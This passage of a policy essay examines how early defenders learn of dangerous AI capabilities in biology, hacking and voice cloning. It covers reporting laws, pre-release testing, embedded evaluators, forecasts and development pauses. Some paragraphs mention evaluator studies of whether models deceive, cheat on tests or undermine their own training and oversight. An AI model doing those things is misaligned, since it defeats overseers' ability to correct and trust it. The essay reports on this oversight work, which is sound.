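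The gap may have been small for longer than that. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, 19 days after rating ChatGPT agent High. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the unwritten know-how of biological work. Two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI had also given gpt-oss-120b extra training meant to make it dangerous and concluded that it stayed below High.

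The table counts the days from each warning to gpt-oss-120b and to Kimi K3, the leader on SecureBio's test.

| Warning | To gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 | To Kimi K3's weights, 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research, 25 February 2025 | 161 | 517 |
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 75 | 431 |
| ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 19 | 375 |

By the time Reflection AI published its results, the three warnings were roughly 21, 18 and 16 months old.

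The last date in either column can't be taken as the point when the dangerous capability became widely available. Reflection AI itself cautions that the test covers answering questions and can't show whether a model would help anyone finish an experiment. In the laboratory trial, nobody failed because they lacked the answer to a multiple-choice question. *ABC-Bench* (2026) went beyond question answering and found that leading models match or beat experts at biology tasks that also require writing software, but these tasks are also done on a computer. The date when a downloadable model can guide an ordinary person through the physical work is unknown and may still be in the future.

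Safeguards give less protection in the meantime than they did in 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though it didn't check whether the answers were right. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking, and that it refused none of the risky biology tasks. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, notes that turning a model's help into a weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions. That gives the developer of a closed model time to notice, but nobody monitors how a downloaded model is used.

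Defenders have had less official notice of AI capabilities in biology than in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI concentrated on hacking when they tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out. A rival developer reported the model's score on the molecular biology test more than three months after anyone could download the weights.

Reflection AI rated the biological risk of its model Beam as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds little to what comparable open-weight models already offer. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether one more release will increase the risk, but it is a poor warning system because every new model can pass by resembling the last one, even if the whole group has become dangerous.

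### How long biological defences take

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 called for American rules on this screening. The resulting framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, starting in late April 2025, about 18 months after the order. In early May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

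Vaccine factories take longer to build. The British government signed an agreement with Moderna in December 2022 for a plant that could switch to a new vaccine in a pandemic. The plant opened 33 months later, in September 2025. Waiting for an outbreak before building one is hardly practical. Even the fastest COVID-19 vaccine took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to its first authorisation, and its makers already had factories.

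Suppose that Kimi K3 marked the end of the window. An 18-month screening project that began with the deep research card would finish on 25 August 2026, about a month late. If officials had waited for the High rating in July 2025, it would finish in January 2027, almost six months late. A 33-month factory project would be 16 months late even with the earliest start. If the real end date is still to come, some of these projects can finish in time, but only if somebody began them on weak notice.

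There is a decent case for doing that. Extra vaccine capacity and disease monitoring also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so the money isn't wasted if the AI forecast turns out wrong. And defenders can't rely on waiting for a real case, as they usually would when notice is weak. A contagious pathogen can spread for weeks before doctors identify it, and investigators might never learn whether the person responsible had used AI.

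### Cloned voices, from the first theft to the first ruling

A fraudster with a cloned voice has to deceive somebody, and that person usually finds out soon afterwards. In March 2019, the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company, and sent €220,000 to a Hungarian account. He grew suspicious when the caller rang again to ask for more money. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, concluded that the thief had used AI to imitate the voice, and The Wall Street Journal reported the case on 30 August.

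By then a student in Belgium had published a free program that could imitate a voice from five seconds of recording. The imitations were rough, but anyone with some technical skill could make them, and no developer could withdraw the capability.

In late 2022, OpenAI developed a much better system, Voice Engine, which needs 15 seconds of speech to clone a voice. OpenAI used it for the ready-made voices in its products, but didn't tell the public it could clone voices until 29 March 2024, at least 15 months later, and then offered it only to a few partners. The delay kept one good tool away from fraudsters but did little to slow the spread of cloning, because others released their tools sooner. ElevenLabs opened its service to the public in January 2023, and within days people were using it to make fake recordings of celebrities saying hateful things.

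Officials knew about AI voice imitation before it was used to target voters in New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, warned families in March 2023 about callers who imitate a relative in trouble. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls that November. On 21 January 2024, two days before the primary, an automated call imitating President Biden's voice urged thousands of voters not to take part. On 8 February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so automated calls that use them are illegal without the recipient's consent.

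| Event | Days until the FCC's ruling |
|---|---|
| Press report of the energy company theft, 30 August 2019 | 1,623 |
| FTC warning to families, 20 March 2023 | 325 |
| New Hampshire calls, 21 January 2024 | 18 |
| OpenAI's disclosure of Voice Engine, 29 March 2024 | −50 |

The FCC's inquiry shows that it was already interested, but the faked voice of the president led it to go from an open-ended inquiry to a ruling in under three weeks. It could move that fast because it only had to interpret an existing law. Neither the capability nor the first observed abuse can explain this timing, since cloning had been possible for years and hadn't changed that January, and the first observed abuse was more than four years old.

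The ruling covers automated and recorded calls, so it also fits the famous case better than the common crime. The thief in 2019 spoke to one man by phone, and that was already fraud. A ban on unwanted robocalls would not have helped the man he called, but a company rule against making payments based only on a phone call would have.

Impostors have continued to get more ambitious. The FBI warned in May 2025 that criminals were sending AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior American officials, and that summer an impostor used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to FTC figures published in 2025. That total covers every kind of impostor scam, and cloned voices probably account for only a small part of it.

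Newer rules mostly require disclosure. Since January 2025, California has required automated calls to announce an artificial voice, and the European Union's AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for generally requiring people who use deepfakes, including cloned voices, to disclose them. Fraudsters won't follow these rules, so the most important protection still comes from banks, employers and relatives who check before sending money.

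### What decides the right date

Biology and voice fraud differ in three ways that matter for a starting date.

One difference between biology and voice fraud is whether people can undo the harm. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most individuals tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, whether or not the voice was real. The harm from an epidemic can't be undone with a refund. Defenders should be willing to start on weaker evidence when the harm is harder to reverse.

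Biology and voice fraud also differ in how visible the abuse is. Victims of voice fraud notice missing money, and some go to the police or the press, so a defender who watches for cases will eventually see them. Someone growing a virus has strong reasons to hide it, so a health ministry can conclude almost nothing from a long period without reported cases.

Finally, the defences take different amounts of time to build. A callback rule takes a day, so a finance department can wait for better evidence. DNA screening takes 18 months and a factory takes 33, so to be ready in time, work on either has to start long before any attack, and perhaps before a convincing uplift trial.

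Hacking falls between the two. A firm with good backups can restore an encrypted server, but leaked medical records stay leaked.

These features vary by defence and harm, so even voice fraud doesn't have a single date. Some banks let customers access their accounts over the phone by using their voice as identification. OpenAI advised phasing this out when it disclosed Voice Engine. A bank needs far longer to move its customers to another method than to write a callback rule, and a thief who passes the voice check can empty an account before its owner notices. These banks had good reason to start replacing the check in 2019, when free software could already imitate a customer from five seconds of speech.

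## What would give defenders earlier notice, and at what cost?

News of a new capability can be delayed inside the developer, on its way to the hospital, or while a manager decides what to do about it. Reporting laws and outside evaluators target the first delay, but so far their information has reached officials and AI researchers more than hospitals. A hospital could gain more by deciding in advance what it will do when a model passes a particular test, which would save two to five months in the worked example. Slowing a model's spread gives more time even to defenders who hear late, but it is the hardest of these measures to impose.

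### What developers must report by law

California, the European Union and New York have created reporting duties for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Internal models | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Release of a frontier model | By release | No | Everyone |
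| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes | Officials |
| SB 53 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Yes | Officials |
| EU AI Act | A model meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Two weeks | Mostly not, unless essential to a product or service | The European Commission, which publishes a list of such models |
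| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Release of such a model | By release, with some extensions | Mostly not | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary where necessary |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | Incidents can involve them | Officials |

Only the first duty reliably informs a hospital. According to Brookings, the release report must summarise the model's capabilities, its intended uses and the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. If xAI had published its results for Grok 4 on release day in 2025, they would have appeared 42 days sooner, and the hospital in the worked example would have finished a month early instead of 12 days late.

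SB 53 hasn't ended late results, though. xAI dated its card for Grok 4.20 at least 47 days after the launch, and Google published new results for its upgraded Deep Think a week late. Neither case proves a breach, because the law requires only summaries, an earlier document may have existed, and companies can argue about whether an update counts as a new model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

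The duty to report on internal use seems more promising because it starts before release, but how much notice it gives depends on when reports are due. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. A three-month cycle starting that day would have produced a summary by 24 May, 47 days after Anthropic announced the model publicly. A report due in March would have come a few weeks before the announcement. For a model that a developer never releases, such as the OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, the summary might be the only notice outsiders get.

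But hospitals won't see these summaries. According to the California Legislature's digest of the law, developers file them confidentially with the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. The separate incident reports may go to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Officials could issue a general warning based on what they read, but the law doesn't require them to. The definition of catastrophe is also narrow. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a model that helps criminals rob hospitals one at a time could fall outside it.

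The case for secrecy is that a public list of unreleased models and their abilities would help thieves and rivals decide what to steal or copy. That justifies keeping the full summaries private. An official could still send Health-ISAC the named task, the comparison with human performance and the cost, because these reveal little about how the model was trained.

The Hugging Face case gives some idea of how much earlier notice incident deadlines would provide. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. A 15-day reporting deadline from that date would have expired on 20 July, one day before OpenAI told the public. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, two days before the models began to break in, but the report would have gone to state officials, and nobody had yet identified Hugging Face as a target. It is also doubtful that what OpenAI knew on 5 July met the legal definition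 of an incident, which in California mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

Short deadlines also have a drawback, because developers have to report before they understand what happened. OpenAI made its first public statement 16 days after it opened the incident, and it still had to clarify its description of the main model later.

The EU's notification rule could give the earliest notice. A developer often knows before training ends that a model will cross the computing threshold, so the Commission may hear of a model before anyone has tested it. But the notice is based on computing power, and every leading model crosses the threshold, so the Commission learns almost nothing about whether a particular model can take over a hospital's network.

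### Government testing before release

A government institute that tests a model before release gets early notice and can pass it on to everyone else by release day. OpenAI says it has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside assessments of GPT-5 covered hacking, planning laboratory work and whether the model would deceive its overseers. Government organisations also had access to Mythos Preview before its announcement.

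How much time this gives defenders depends on when the testers publish. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out, and UK AISI published its results for GLM-5.2 31 days after. Publishing the GLM-5.2 results as early as the Kimi K3 ones would have given defenders another 35 days, which still wouldn't have been enough for a five-month project. Results for closed models can come early enough, but without the testing timeline that *Evaluation Cards* recommends, outsiders can't tell how many weeks governments knew before the public did.

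Giving more people access to a model before release also creates more ways for it to leak. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. Those researchers could obtain the weights, whereas testers who use a model through the developer's servers can't leak them. Such testers can still leak what they learn about the model, and a testing institute is an attractive target for spies.

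The bigger limitation is that developers can often avoid a test they don't want. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on a hosted service before publishing the weights, so the institutes could test the model before the weights were public. If a developer publishes the weights on the first day, the institutes can't test the model beforehand.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The model was banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment,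 desks and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it can't veto publication.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September, but what followed was narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people staying for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their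 own training or oversight.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but credited OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners. Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

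The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right may prove as valuable as the access. Without it, a four-month study of one training stage could have appeared under a title suggesting that outsiders had checked the whole company.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) raises the more basic objection that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR had itself disclosed those ties and that it shares a building with some AI company staff. Its later work at Anthropic raised similar problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague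 without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions.

The best reply to Gyges is that METR later published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. This answers the worry that METR lacks courage better than the worry that it lacks power. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR could only report the cancellation.

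Hospitals have gained almost nothing so far. These teams mostly study how models behave and how well companies supervise them, and much less what a criminal could do with an open-weight copy. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which might eventually give health ministries earlier notice of AI capabilities in biology. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies have agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Whether defenders benefit will depend on what those auditors are allowed to share, and with whom.

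### Checking what Anthropic had told the public

Inside access makes it possible to compare what a developer publishes with what it knows. METR did this between 12 August and 29 October 2026, starting two months before Anthropic announced the six-person team. With the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR interviewed people at Anthropic and examined internal data to see how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

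Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

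Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at capabilities progressing twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Even the small difference between a speedup of 1.97 and one of 2 can therefore matter. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

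Anthropic's public statement was defensible, and its overall judgement of the risk held up when checked. But the statement understated the acceleration and left out the most useful thing Anthropic knew, that it might already have crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion either. Two checks of one topic at one company can't establish how honest developers are about hacking. But they do suggest that when a developer says it hasn't reached a threshold yet, readers should allow for the possibility that it already has.

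The correction took a long time. METR published on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic's report and 113 days after the date the report covered. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Outsiders could hardly have worked out for themselves how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone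 who looked only at public models could still have argued for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace.

The finding is relevant to how much notice defenders get, even though it isn't about hacking. If the pace of progress really has doubled, as much progress now happens between reports published every three months as used to happen between reports published every six.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports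 this.

Companies don't always redact so heavily. Anthropic could veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. When METR examined models inside four companies early in the year, it found no important redactions beyond those it noted. The secrets companies guard most closely seem to be about how to make models better. Hospitals don't need those, so trade secrecy is a much weaker objection to telling defenders what a model can do than to publishing research data.

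### How good are the forecasts?

Only a forecast can warn defenders before a capability exists, so in principle forecasts can give earlier notice than any law. Their value depends on how often forecasters are right. The record is short and covers two different questions: when a new capability will appear, and when an existing one will spread.

| Forecast | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
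| UK AISI's older general lag of 4–8 months, counted from Mythos Preview's announcement | Spread | Correct. GLM-5.3 took 4.7 months and Kimi K3.1 Pro 6.9 |
| Anthropic's Jason Clinton, June 2026: 7–10 months from then | Spread | Too late. GLM-5.3 came 2.1 months after the forecast and Kimi K3.1 Pro 4.4 |
| The earlier trend in exploiting flaws | New capability | Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of it |
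| OpenAI, February 2025: models "on the cusp" of helping novices with known biological threats | New capability | OpenAI gave its High rating 142 days later, but the laboratory trial found no clear effect |
| Ryan Greenblatt: AI would speed up research 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | New capability | Probably too low. METR estimated about twice the old pace of progress at Anthropic |

The measured lag did better than an expert's estimate, and predictions of when a capability would spread did better than predictions of when a new one would appear. This is roughly what one would expect, because existing models can be copied and the timing of past copies can guide predictions, whereas nobody knew in advance that one model would jump seven months ahead of trend. That error is as long as the whole lag in hacking, so a hospital that relied on the trend to predict when Mythos-level exploits would first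 appear could have lost all its time to prepare.

Five forecasts are far too few to calculate anyone's accuracy rate, and some are hard to score. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and METR may not have been measuring quite the same thing, and Mowshowitz says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up either. Still, the pattern supports a modest rule that defenders should wait for evidence that a closed model has the capability, then use the measured lag to set the deadline.

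False alarms are the usual objection to acting on forecasts, and they can be cheaper than they look. Suppose a hospital wastes $100,000 if it replaces equipment early and the forecast is wrong, and loses $500,000 on average if it doesn't and the forecast is right. Calling the first amount *c*, the second *L* and the chance that the forecast is right *p*, early replacement pays when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

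which works out at any *p* above c ÷ (L + c), or 17 per cent. The hospital could be wrong five times in six and still break even. The sum leaves out the finance director's patience, which may not survive five false alarms, and it assumes that the hospital can estimate *p* at all.

### Deciding before the result arrives

AI developers already apply agreed triggers to themselves, and a trigger can change what a company does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of its Astra model's development after internal tests showed significant progress in programming and hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

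The weakness is that the developer writes the trigger, runs the test, decides whether the model has passed, and can later change the trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for both automated research and novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. There may have been good reasons for both, but a hospital shouldn't base its plans on a threshold that the developer can change.

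A defender can decide in advance how it will respond to a report of a new AI capability. For example, a hospital's board might agree to buy replacement equipment once a government institute reports that any model has completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The hospital could choose the equipment and get the money approved before that report comes out.

In the worked example, the hospital finished in month 9, three months late, partly because the finance director waited two months for a second opinion. With a trigger agreed in advance, the hospital would have skipped that wait and finished in month 7. If it had also done the three months of planning and approval beforehand, it would have had only two months of work left and finished in month 4, two months early.

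The dates for Mythos Preview lead to a similar result. UK AISI's finding that the model could complete the simulated attack was public by 30 April. A hospital starting its full five months of work that day would have finished 33 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, while one with its plans and money ready would have finished 59 days before the release. These figures are only calculations, and no public case from 2026 shows a hospital doing this. If a board sets money aside in the spring, another department will want it by the summer.

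Choosing the test is the hard part. If the trigger is too easy, the hospital acts on a result that has little to do with its own network. If it requires an open-weight model to pass, attackers may already have the model by the time the result comes. A test can also stop being useful, as some of Anthropic's did when its models became too good for them. Few hospitals have anyone who could choose between benchmarks, so it makes sense for them to share this work. A body like Health-ISAC could maintain one trigger for all its members.

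### Buying time

Giving selected defenders early access to a model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, gives them earlier notice without changing the date of wide availability. The objection is partly about fairness. A large bank that can test its systems months before a smaller competitor gains a commercial advantage as well as a safer network, and the developer decides who gets early access. Early access for software suppliers is easier to justify, because everyone who installs their fixes benefits. It also helps hospitals more, because they depend on those fixes.

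A hold before open release delays wide availability for everyone. A hospital that started five months of work when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have finished ten days late with Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3, and 24 days late without it. Two weeks adds little to a five-month project, but it is useful when the project is nearly done. A hold gains no time if another developer has already published an equally capable model, so it helps most when the model is the first of its kind.

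Amodei proposed a more ambitious plan, meant for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei doesn't support a general pause.

The wait would delay the next capability but do little about the one that already exists. If research is going at twice its old pace and stops completely for 60 to 90 days a year, the company makes 1.5 to 1.7 years' worth of progress at the old pace in that year, instead of two. This is a rough upper limit on the wait's effect. The real effect would be smaller because staff would keep working with older models.

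The effect of Amodei's wait would also depend on who else waits. Bernardi and colleagues argue that controls on what developers build get less practical as the number of developers grows, though they think rules aimed at the current leaders, as Amodei's wait is, may remain workable. If developers of open-weight models kept going, they would gain up to three months on the leaders. The gain might be smaller because, as Buck and Anders note, these developers have probably relied a good deal on training with stronger models' answers, and they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down.

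David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to protect itself from competition, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit, because Anthropic can afford risk assessors and embedded evaluators and a new company may not be able to. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, so the plan looks more like an agreement among the leaders than one company's scheme.

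The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A wait that applies only to a much stronger model burdens the leading company most and doesn't affect a small competitor. The charge applies more to government power to block training, because officials might come to rely on the big companies' advice about whom to block. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by setting a size threshold, as California did when it placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even a rule that benefits Anthropic can give hospitals time to prepare.

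What the developer does during the wait matters more to a hospital. If the developer keeps the model off the market for those 60 to 90 days and publishes what it can do on the first day, a lag of four to seven months becomes a usable window of roughly six to ten. The wait alone doesn't guarantee either step. A developer could release the model at once and hold it back only from its own researchers, or say nothing until the wait was over, and the hospital would hear no earlier than it does now.
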